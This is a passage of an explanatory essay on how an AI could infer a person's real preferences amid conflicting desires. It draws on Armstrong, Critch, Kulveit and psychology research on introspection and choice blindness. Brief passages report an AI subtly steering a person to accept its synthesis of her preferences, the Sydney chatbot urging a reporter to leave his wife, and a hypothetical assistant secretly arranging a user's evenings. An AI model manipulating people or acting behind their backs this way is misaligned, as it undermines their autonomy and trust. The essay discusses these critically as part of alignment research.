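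The third target is a learned copy of the whole person, including the parts, the rule and the model of the world. Kulveit sees this as roughly what happens by default when developers train a large model on human data and ignore the problem. It is unclear what the AI should do with the copy. If it runs the copy with more computing power, some parts may gain more than others, because some values are harder to compute. A concern for justice, for example, may need far more computation than a liking for sugar. The outcome might then depend more on how the parts grew than on what the person originally wanted.

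Kulveit's two stories are invented, and an assistant could avoid both disasters by asking the user before it acted. They are still useful because the assistants make opposite mistakes. The first acts as if the request expressed everything the user wanted, and the second gives it almost no weight. Ana's assistant could make the first mistake by sending wine whenever she asked, or the second by deciding that she was really lonely and arranging her evenings without telling her.

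Kulveit also gives a real case in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he was also looking for a shocking story, and Sydney did rather well at giving him one. This shows how easily almost any behaviour can count as doing what a person with conflicting desires wants.

### Armstrong's synthesis

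In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong describes his proposed procedure for turning a person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function. He and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, so he looks for preferences in people's mental models, the simplified pictures they use to compare possibilities. Someone may picture going to the cinema with a friend and going alone, and judge the first to be better. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*, because it covers only a small part of what the person cares about.

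Few of these comparisons are in a person's mind at any moment, so the AI would also have to work out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants the questions short because a long one might create a preference instead of finding it. He would weight each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it, but give less weight to preferences about very unfamiliar situations, such as a world in which plants are conscious, because people's concepts may not apply there.

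The AI then extends the partial preferences to cover more situations and combines them. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It combines preferences about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, so as to avoid a large loss on any one of them. Armstrong expects addition to produce compromises naturally, because a person's preferences are rarely exact opposites. Someone with both altruistic and murderous inclinations could do charity work and play violent video games.

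Whether addition produces a compromise depends on the numbers. Suppose Ana's resolution and her craving have equal weight, and each gives a score out of 10 to three plans:

| Plan | Resolution | Craving | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never drink | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Wine on Saturdays | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Wine on any evening | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Adding the scores ranks the compromise last and leaves the two extremes tied. A rule that picks the plan whose lower score is highest, which is roughly how Armstrong would protect identity preferences, chooses wine on Saturdays. If Saturday wine satisfied the craving a little better and scored 5, the sum would be 11 and both rules would choose the compromise. So a designer may decide whether Ana gets a compromise by classifying her motives as being about the world or about who she is.

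*Meta-preferences*, which include second-order desires, can change both the weights and the default rules. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the procedure sorts preferences by level and works from the top down, updating its method after each level. But a higher-level preference does not automatically win. For example, a vague wish to conform need not override a strong love for a particular person. The procedure therefore handles the case of the man who is ashamed of his attraction to other men better than the simplest reflective view does, at least if his attraction is strong and his shame is fairly weak.

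On evenings when Ana passes the shop, her desire to stop (4) loses to her craving (5) plus her liking for the taste (1), at the strengths used earlier. Suppose her wish to be free of the craving cuts its weight by 80%, to 1. Abstaining then wins by 4 to 2. If the same wish cuts the weight by only 20%, to 4, drinking wins by 5 to 4. Frankfurt would give a rejected craving no weight, but Armstrong's procedure needs a rule for how much weight a meta-preference can remove.

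Several other steps rest on the designer's judgment. Armstrong acknowledges that identifying preferences with mental models is a choice that no fact requires. The designer must also decide how long a period counts as the present, since a short one gives passing urges too much weight and a long one leaves more room for manipulation. Armstrong rejects adjusting a person's values until the person approves of them, because the values could drift very far first. He wants the result to stay close to the person's starting preferences, but he does not give the person a veto, because some of those preferences rest on false beliefs.

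Armstrong therefore aims for an adequate synthesis rather than an ideal one. He says that if a small change to the procedure would lead to disaster, something is wrong with the whole approach. This test is sensible but weak for everyday purposes, because two procedures could both avoid disaster and still give different answers about Ana's Saturdays.

People may also refuse the result. Armstrong expects that if a machine told someone what they really preferred, they would almost inevitably say no. He suggests involving the person in the synthesis, and raises the possibility that an AI with a fairly safe result might subtly steer them towards accepting it. One reader replied that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more, which seems right. Also, if the steering works, Ana's agreement is no longer evidence that the synthesis got her preferences right.

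### Critch's theorem

The parts of a mind may disagree about facts as well as goals. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved a result about two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. The players could be two countries, or a couple who share a robot. A policy for the machine is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Critch showed that under any such policy, the machine must always choose the action that maximises

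w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the players' starting weights, and P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities each player gave to what the machine has observed so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂] are the utilities each player now expects from an action, based on that player's own beliefs. A player who predicts the observations better therefore gains influence over what the machine does.

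Players who disagree about what will happen can make bets that both like. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice everything when the cake looks red and Bob everything when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that kept fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's preferences could not follow this policy.

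To apply this to Ana, suppose that two parts of her mind start with a weight of 0.5 each, and that her assistant can see how well she sleeps. The part that favours sobriety gives a probability of 0.8 to a bad night after drinking, and the part that favours wine gives it 0.4. She drinks on three evenings and sleeps badly each time. The weights become

0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 and 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.032

The first part now has 8 times as much influence as the second, because each bad night doubled the ratio. If abstaining tonight is worth 1 to the first part and drinking is worth 3 to the second, drinking would have won at the start by 1.5 to 0.5. Now abstaining wins by 0.256 to 0.096. The second part still values wine as much as before, but it has lost most of its influence because it predicted badly.

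Kulveit calls this "somewhat cruel". A mind has limited resources, so a part that uses them to work out a complicated value has fewer left for making predictions, which gives the parts with simple values an advantage. Critch's side replies that both players would accept the arrangement in advance, because each expects to win the bets. That is a strong argument for two countries, but the parts of Ana's mind never agreed to such an arrangement.

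The theorem also requires the players to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Parts of one brain may share much of their information, and if they share all their beliefs, Critch's result leaves their weights unchanged. In Kulveit's toy model, all the parts share one picture of the world, so none would lose influence this way. For a real person, it seems better to correct a part's forecasts than to discount its goals. If Ana's loneliness makes her bad at guessing which friends will be free, her assistant should stop relying on those guesses, but she still needs company as much as before.

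Critch suggests that something like the theorem could operate within one person. Someone implicitly following a Pareto optimal policy for several outlooks would shift towards the values of the outlook whose predictions were most accurate, and might experience this as finding the answer to a moral question. But the theorem does not determine how much weight each outlook starts with. A policy that serves only one player is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem is compatible with ignoring Ana's craving or with ignoring everything except the craving.

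### Parts that deserve no weight

Hardly anyone would give weight to every motive. moridinamael (2021), in *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, supposes that a mind consists of many small agents and asks which of them an AI should ignore. Most people probably have a part like a two-year-old who wants instant obedience, and perhaps one indistinguishable from Sauron, the tyrant in *The Lord of the Rings*. But an AI that discarded everything selfish or embarrassing might also discard sex, competition and the pursuit of status, and few people would want that.

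One proposal is for an AI to score each part of a mind by how all the other parts would fare if that part were satisfied. The AI would add up the scores, perhaps counting the suffering caused, and ignore any part with a very low total. Suppose satisfying Ana's craving scores −1 for her concern for her health, −1 for her loyalty to her sister, −1 for her pride and +1 for her loneliness, for a total of −2. If the designer instead lists her concern for her health as three concerns, about her liver, her sleep and her weight, and scores each −1, the total falls to −4. The method also favours whatever most of the parts already accept. In the man who is ashamed of his attraction to other men, a large group of motives that his community shaped could give the attraction such a low total that the AI would ignore it.

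Another possible test is whether a part of the mind would remain after the person learned the truth. Some people live by a belief they have never noticed, and lose it as soon as they see it clearly. An AI that proved to people that their lives had no cosmic meaning, and then removed their sense of meaning, would leave them much worse off, according to moridinamael, who therefore rejects this test as a general rule. moridinamael prefers gentle help with inner conflicts that a person can resolve, and would give great weight to what the whole person says they want, both before and after getting it.

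It is still unclear who should apply these tests. If Ana's deliberative self does, the other parts have only as much weight as it gives them, and the compromise becomes a version of considered judgment. If a designer does, someone other than Ana may decide which of her motives count. Asking the whole person avoids both problems when she gives a consistent answer, but Ana's answer depends on when she is asked, since she refuses wine at breakfast and asks for it at seven.

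## How well people know their own motives, and how they judge a true self

Asking Ana what she wants is useful only if she knows. She might be wrong about why she drinks, for example if she blames a hard day at work when the cause was her route past the shop. She might also be wrong about what she wants, for example if she says she wants to stop drinking but doesn't want to. Her considered judgment can still be a good guide to her preferences when she is wrong about many causes, because she can reject her craving without knowing what sets it off. Mistakes about what she wants would make it a much worse guide, but most of the famous experiments on self-knowledge concern causes.

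### Reasons people give for their choices

In the best known of these experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded from this and many similar results that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. They proposed that people explain a choice by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

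In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Hardly any of them mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations may still be right. If 10% would have said "Tide" anyway, the word pairs made no difference to about half of those who said it. Even for the other half, having a mother who used Tide may have been part of the cause.

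A third experiment is harder to explain away. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the cold version found all three irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings. Instead, they said his appearance and accent had made them dislike him, which reversed cause and effect.

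People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. When a power saw ran outside the room during a film, 55% of viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although ratings were no lower than in a quiet room. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also admit that they predicted what would have an effect no better than their participants did.

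The stockings have attracted the most criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people examined the pairs one at a time from left to right. If they preferred each new pair that was at least as good as the one before, they would end up choosing the last pair, because the stockings were identical. Someone who followed this rule was judging quality, and could truthfully deny that position mattered. Similarly, Newell and Shanks argue, if a person views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, it would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

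A commentary published with Newell and Shanks adds that identical stockings give people no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they give will be wrong. Testing self-knowledge this way is like testing colour vision in the dark. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy paper, objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, which is different from observing oneself decide.

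These criticisms weaken the stocking experiment much more than the one with the teacher. Ana may therefore be quite wrong about what makes her drink, especially if the cause is something as ordinary as a shop window. To find out whether the shop matters, an assistant should compare her evenings rather than rely on her explanation.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people had overlooked an influence, but not that any particular person's explanation was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a conjuring trick to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds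 he secretly handed over the other one.

People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. Many explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that fit only the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had really chosen, praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*.

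Choice blindness extends beyond faces. Shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas noticed no more than a third of the swaps, according to *Choice Blindness* (2006). In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions with a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. This result is the most troubling for considered judgment, because a moral opinion is much closer to what philosophers mean by a value than a preference between strangers' faces is.

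But people may notice a swap and not mention it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a replication with 32 people in Singapore, who mentioned 16.9% of the swaps at the time. By the time they had answered a general question about problems with the task, 75% of them had reported at least one swap. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, the share of manipulations people detected also rose steeply when the researchers counted later reports.

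Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this explanation directly. They moved the task to a computer, so that no conjuring trick could persuade people that the wrong picture had to be theirs. They measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and asked them afterwards which pictures had been wrong. In the first experiment 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the second 23 people chose between black-and-white faces.

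| Experiment | Material | Swaps reported at once | Swaps reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness* | Identification decisions | 18.9% | 60.9% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Black-and-white faces | 59.8% | 71.7% |

In the experiment with colour photographs, ten people never mentioned a swap during the task, but afterwards they correctly picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had simply given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them at the time.

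This is good evidence that earlier studies exaggerated choice blindness, though some of the effect is probably real. With faces, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned. A wider pupil also does not prove that someone consciously noticed anything. And Vogel found that people miss false feedback even when researchers tell them to look for it.

The people who knowingly defended a picture they had not chosen gave reasons when asked because the situation seemed to call for them. Suppose Ana's assistant mistakenly records that she asked for wine on Thursdays, and then asks her why. She might give a sensible reason, but the assistant would be wrong to treat it as confirmation that she had made the request.

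### Invented explanations after brain surgery

Some people invented explanations for their own actions after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then pointed to a related picture with each hand, a chicken with his right and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

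Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for behaviour whose causes it doesn't know. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes that researchers have since applied the idea to people with intact brains. That is a large step, because the patient's speech system had been surgically cut off from information about the snow, and Ana's brain has no such gap between her craving and her speech. There have also been very few of these patients, and they do not all behave alike. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues tested two who could report, in words or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of vision.

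The case shows that a sincere, fluent explanation can be false and can feel the same to the speaker as a true one. It doesn't show how often this happens to other people. The patient's mistake was also about why he had pointed to the shovel, not about what he wanted, since he had no particular wish for a shovel.

### When people report accurately

A fairer test would give people real reasons and then compare their reports with their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this with choices between rental homes and between films. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared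 them with the reported weights.

The correlation between the weights participants reported and the weights they actually used averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match. Many participants had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

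Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed observer's guess. Morris and colleagues therefore showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for estimating the weights accurately. The participants' own reports were still more accurate, even though they were not paid for accuracy. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the actual weights as the observers' estimates did, and for films, five times as much.

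People were worse at describing *how* they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% by guessing. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate. So Ana's confidence that she knows herself is weak evidence that she does.

Earlier studies had found much less insight, partly because of how they measured it. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study in which the weights that 13 stockbrokers said they gave to facts about a company had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights in their actual judgments. But they also describe a study of family doctors who had decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts of how different doctors had weighed the symptoms and picked the three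 most like their own. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People may recognise a description of how they decide even when they could not have produced it.

Better questions also help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, they detected the swap in 80% of cases. The interviews may have worked partly by fixing the chosen face in people's memories rather than by revealing hidden causes. Even so, an assistant that asks Ana to go through last Tuesday evening step by step will probably learn more than one that asks why she drinks.

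Morris and colleagues told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and choosing a flat on a screen involves nothing like a craving. So their results are most relevant to the choices Ana makes when she is calm. Those choices also matter most on Watson's version of the reflective view, which relies on calm judgment.

### Errors about what one wants

The weights in these experiments are both causes and wants. If Ana chooses flats mainly by size, size helps to explain her choice and is also something she wants in a flat. In the stocking and shovel experiments, the causes of people's choices were not also things they wanted. A shopper who was wrong about why she took the last pair still wanted good stockings. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do.

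However, some of the studies they review do seem to show people misjudging their own attitudes. In 1967 Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played sounds that these people believed were their own heartbeats. The beats sped up before electric shocks but not for pictures of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were meaningless, but they did not report less fear. They may have misjudged their fear, or they may have been just as afraid but a little braver.

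In another study, students wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinions. They could report what they now believed but did not know it had changed. Similarly, Ana could be right that she wants to stop drinking but wrong that she has always wanted to.

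Choice blindness can change preferences too. In a later experiment with faces, Johansson (2013) had people choose a second time from the same pairs. They were more likely to pick a face they had first rejected if it had been handed to them as their own choice. So someone who defends the wrong face may be mistaken about her preference, or she may have just formed a new one. If she has formed a new one, her reasons may be honest.

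People can also reject what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave people the outcome they had wanted but made it seem that they had reached it through the wrong movement. Some confidently rejected the outcome, which also changed their later preferences. Preferences between strangers' faces are probably weak enough for a small influence to reverse them. Ana has repeated her wish to stop on 30 mornings and spent money on it, so a single misleading record is less likely to reverse it. But her assistant could still influence her where she has thought less, such as about whether she would like wine on Saturdays.

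In *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2017) suggests a way to look for hidden preferences without asking about them. He compares the conscious mind to a blind man whose guide dog pulls him one way or another. The man feels the pull but can't tell what the dog has seen. Suppose an employer consciously wants to treat men and women equally but has an unconscious preference for men. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's sex, the employer can tell where the pull comes from and discount it. If one applicant also has a PhD and the other an MBA, the employer will tend to favour the man whichever degree he has, and may believe the degree is the reason.

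The same test could show whether Ana makes her vows for her sister's sake. Her assistant could offer two plans for drinking less that are identical except that her sister would hear about one of them. If Ana says she has no preference, she may be right, or she may be playing down an influence she can recognise. The assistant could then offer plans that also differ in price and length. If she keeps choosing the one her sister would hear about, but gives price or length as her reason each time, her sister's opinion probably matters more to her than she thinks. Ana might then say that of course she wants her sister's approval, and be happy to endorse the want that the test revealed.

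### From intention to action

Even if Ana knows what she wants, her intention may have little effect on what she does. People who intend to do something are more likely to do it, but this might only mean that they intend what they were going to do anyway. To test whether intentions change behaviour, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled the results of 47 experiments in a 2006 meta-analysis. In each experiment, researchers had strengthened one group's intentions, for example to exercise or to use condoms, and then compared its behaviour with another group's.

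On average, intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people normally differ, and behaviour changed by 0.36. If behaviour follows the usual bell curve, the average person with a strengthened intention did better than about 64% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there had been no effect. For physical activity alone, Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau found in 2012 that raising intentions by 0.45 changed behaviour by only 0.15.

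Conscious intentions therefore do affect behaviour, but much less than people usually hope. Some of the effect may not even come from the intentions, since a programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how. Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran found across 94 tests that people reached their goals considerably more often (an average effect of 0.65) if they planned exactly when and how to act, for example "if I leave work by the north door, then I will walk home by the river". Such a plan could hardly help people who had no wish to reach the goal. At least part of the gap between intention and behaviour must therefore come from forgetting, distraction and habit, though Caplan might see the gap as evidence that many of the intentions were never sincere. Ana's ten sober evenings out of 30 are compatible with a sincere wish to stop drinking.

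A more radical doubt is whether conscious decisions cause actions at all. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they liked and to note where a moving spot was when they decided. Electrical activity in the brain began to rise about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported deciding only about 200 milliseconds before it. Many readers inferred that the decision happened in the brain before the person was aware of it.

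In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation for the slow rise in brain activity before a movement. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and someone with no reason to move at any particular moment may move when the drift crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned to the moment of movement will then show a slow rise, even though no decision took place at its start. A later study compared people who moved with people who did not. Their brain activity differed clearly only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they decide. These reported times are not very precise, since delaying the sight or sound of a movement makes people report a later decision.

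Libet's experiment therefore does not show that conscious decisions come too late to matter. It also concerns movements that people have no reason to make at any particular moment. Ana bought her delivery blocker after thinking about a month of evenings, and a half-second difference in timing does not affect whether that thinking influenced her. In another commentary published with Newell and Shanks's paper, Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo argue that conscious thought is especially useful for connecting the present with the past and future. They doubt that consciousness alone produces any behaviour, and leave open whether the act of choosing is conscious.

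### Judging someone else's true self

The deliberative self is fairly reliable about what a person values, unreliable about what causes their behaviour, and only partly in control of it. This does not establish that it is the real person. Many people nevertheless feel sure that Ana "really" wants to stop drinking, and a series of experiments suggests that their certainty may depend less on Ana than on their own view of drinking.

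In 2014, the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published three studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self*. In the first, people read about characters who had changed for the better, such as a neglectful father who became a caring one, or for the worse. They then judged how much the new behaviour came from the character's true self, the person he really was deep down. They attributed changes for the better to the true self more than changes for the worse.

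People might think this because kindness usually is a deeper part of a person than neglect. The second study therefore used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Both groups read the same descriptions, but each tended to see the true self in the changes that fitted its own values.

The third study tested whether people place the true self in beliefs or in feelings. In one version of the story, a man called Mark believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. In another, he believes that it is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Participants did not consistently place Mark's true self in either his belief or his feelings. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to place it in whichever was more favorable to homosexuality, and it made little difference whether that was the belief or the feelings.

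Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe reported in 2015 that such judgments also help explain when people call someone weak-willed. People are more likely to do so when they disapprove of what the person ends up doing. Someone who thinks drinking is bad may therefore see Ana's evenings as weakness, while someone who finds her resolution joyless might say that in the evenings she finally relaxes and is herself.

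The tendency to see the true self as good is widespread. In 2018, De Freitas and colleagues found it to a similar degree among people in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. They had expected it might be weaker in the last three, where people tend to define themselves more by their relationships. Americans with a low opinion of human beings in general also showed it. Four countries are a small sample, but the tendency does not seem to depend on optimism about people or on a specifically American idea of the self.

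### Expression of values or evidence about a person

On one reading of these experiments, calling something a person's true self mainly expresses approval of it. The political split strongly supports this reading. Liberals and conservatives had the same information about Mark, so the difference between their judgments must come from the judges. In separate studies, De Freitas, Knobe and colleagues found that people also think a nation keeps its identity better when it becomes more just than when it becomes less just. A nation has no hidden motives that could explain this, so people seem to assume that things in general are good in essence.

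On the other reading, people use their values as a rough guide to something real. Most people do want to be good parents, so someone who knows nothing else about a neglectful father may reasonably guess that he would be glad to change. People may also disagree about facts. If liberals are more likely to think that sexual orientation is lasting and hard to change, they have a reason to place Mark's true self in his attraction, whether or not they approve of it. But this does not explain the version in which he has negative feelings about homosexuality, because liberals then tend to place his true self in his belief.

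The two readings can both be partly true. A judge's values may be a fair guide to someone's true self when that person shares them, but a bad one otherwise. The political split shows that judges' values influence their verdicts, but those verdicts could still be right or wrong about Mark. For example, an observer could check Mark's motives and emotions for Sripada's four marks of a care without deciding whether homosexuality is acceptable.

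The experiments weaken arguments that rely on intuitions about examples. Readers readily agree that Frankfurt's unwilling addict really wants to stop, and that Huckleberry Finn's sympathy is more truly his own than his principles. The first verdict favours reflection and the second favours feeling, but both favour the side that most modern readers think better. Neither verdict is therefore very good evidence for a theory that places the real person in reflection or in feeling. The findings do less harm to arguments that do not use such intuitions, such as Watson's argument that a person can question one value only by relying on others. They also do not affect Byrnes's claim that the active self is part of the brain's model of itself, since that claim is about how people see themselves.

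An observer can check for this bias by reversing the values in the case. Suppose Ben says on 30 mornings that he wants to stop being so strict and have a glass of wine with his friends in the evening. He has paid 40 dollars for a wine subscription, but on 20 of the 30 evenings habitual anxiety about alcohol keeps him home. Someone who thinks Ana really wants what she says she wants in the morning, because she is calm then and has paid to support her resolution, should think the same of Ben. If they decide that Ben's anxiety is his better judgment, they are relying on their own opinion of alcohol in at least one case.

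## Why behaviour and brain data alone do not settle what a person wants

An observer with no opinion about alcohol and unlimited data on Ana would still face a formal problem. Her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, and the observer sees only the combined result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither more observation nor favouring simple explanations is enough to separate the two factors.

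### Planners and rewards

Their argument uses three terms. A *policy*, π, is a complete list of what a person would do in every situation. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, habits and biases. Behaviour is then a planner applied to a reward:

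p(R) = π

The observer wants to know the person's reward function, R, but can learn only their policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage by assuming that π and how the world works are already fully known, so more observation would add nothing.

Suppose Ana passes the shop on 20 evenings out of 30, and her policy is to drink on those evenings and abstain on the others. At least five different combinations of what she wants (the reward) and how she turns wants into actions (the planner) would produce this policy.

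| Planner | Reward | What an assistant serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 for drinking after passing the shop and for abstaining on other evenings, 0 for anything else | Bring wine only when she has passed the shop |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | The same numbers with a minus sign | Bring wine only when she has not passed the shop |
| Fixed habit: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular, since she has no preference |
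| Weak-willed: picks the highest reward, but always drinks after passing the shop | 1 for abstaining, 0 for drinking | Never bring wine |
| Perverse: picks the lowest reward, but always drinks after passing the shop | −1 for abstaining, 0 for drinking | Bring wine every evening |

All five pairs predict 20 evenings of drinking. They also make the same predictions about what Ana would do if someone closed the shop or moved her to another town, because a policy covers even situations that never arise. No experiment on her behaviour could therefore distinguish between them.

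The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy. What Ana does in the evenings is therefore compatible with a reward for collecting stamps.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inferring preferences from behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change how a person ranks options, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear if the observer knows that the person is rational and can watch them in enough different environments. But new environments don't help when the observer doesn't know the person's planner, the process that turns preferences into actions, because each leaves the same doubt about whether the person did what they wanted.

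The ambiguity can also lead to bad decisions. The *regret* of a decision is the gap between the best available result and the actual one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing proof that a helper who knows nothing about the reward can't guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible. Say that Ana's preferred kind of evening scores 1 and the other kind −1, so a wrong decision has a regret of 2. If her assistant brings wine with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) if she wants wine and 2q if she doesn't. One of these is always at least 1, so the assistant can't guarantee a lower expected regret than it would get by tossing a coin.

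### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists usually prefer simple ones. This would rule out the anti-rational and perverse versions of Ana if they were more complex than the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

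Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for any of the pairs that fit Ana is 10,000 bits long. Applying that pair's planner to its reward produces her policy, so a program for the policy is barely longer. A few more instructions turn the policy into any one of the first three pairs in the table. For the fixed habit, the added instruction is "do this whatever the reward". For the rational pair, it is "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, then pick the highest score". If such instructions take 50 bits, these pairs need little more than 10,050 bits however complicated Ana is, so they are always among the simplest explanations of her behaviour.

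The weak-willed and perverse pairs differ only by minus signs, and a program can find the lowest number as easily as the highest. If one pair takes 12,000 bits, the other takes about 12,000 too. So an observer can't use simplicity to work out whether Ana wants to stop drinking or wants to drink every night.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these few operations briefly. A language designed so that a single symbol stood for the weak-willed pair and every other pair took pages would have the answer built into it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex doesn't help either, since one could describe Ana as acting from habit on weekdays and as a perfect maximiser at weekends.

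Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair most people would find sensible is longer than the degenerate ones. They give three arguments. First, a sensible pair has to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and between people, and one person's judgment can change after hearing a good argument, so a pair that embodies one such judgment contains information that is not in the behaviour. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

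These arguments are only suggestive. A sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, particularly if the brain keeps goals and planning fairly separate. But its mirror image would be about as short, so an observer would still need at least one assumption that does not come from the data, such as that people tend to pursue what they want rather than avoid it.

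Physicists can rule out some ways of dividing the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, which answers the objection that the argument proves too much. A "law" that merely listed everything that ever happened would fit the history, but it could not predict what would have happened from a different start, so physicists have a reason to reject it. The five versions of Ana make the same predictions about every situation, so there is no such reason to reject any of them.

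### Assumptions about human error

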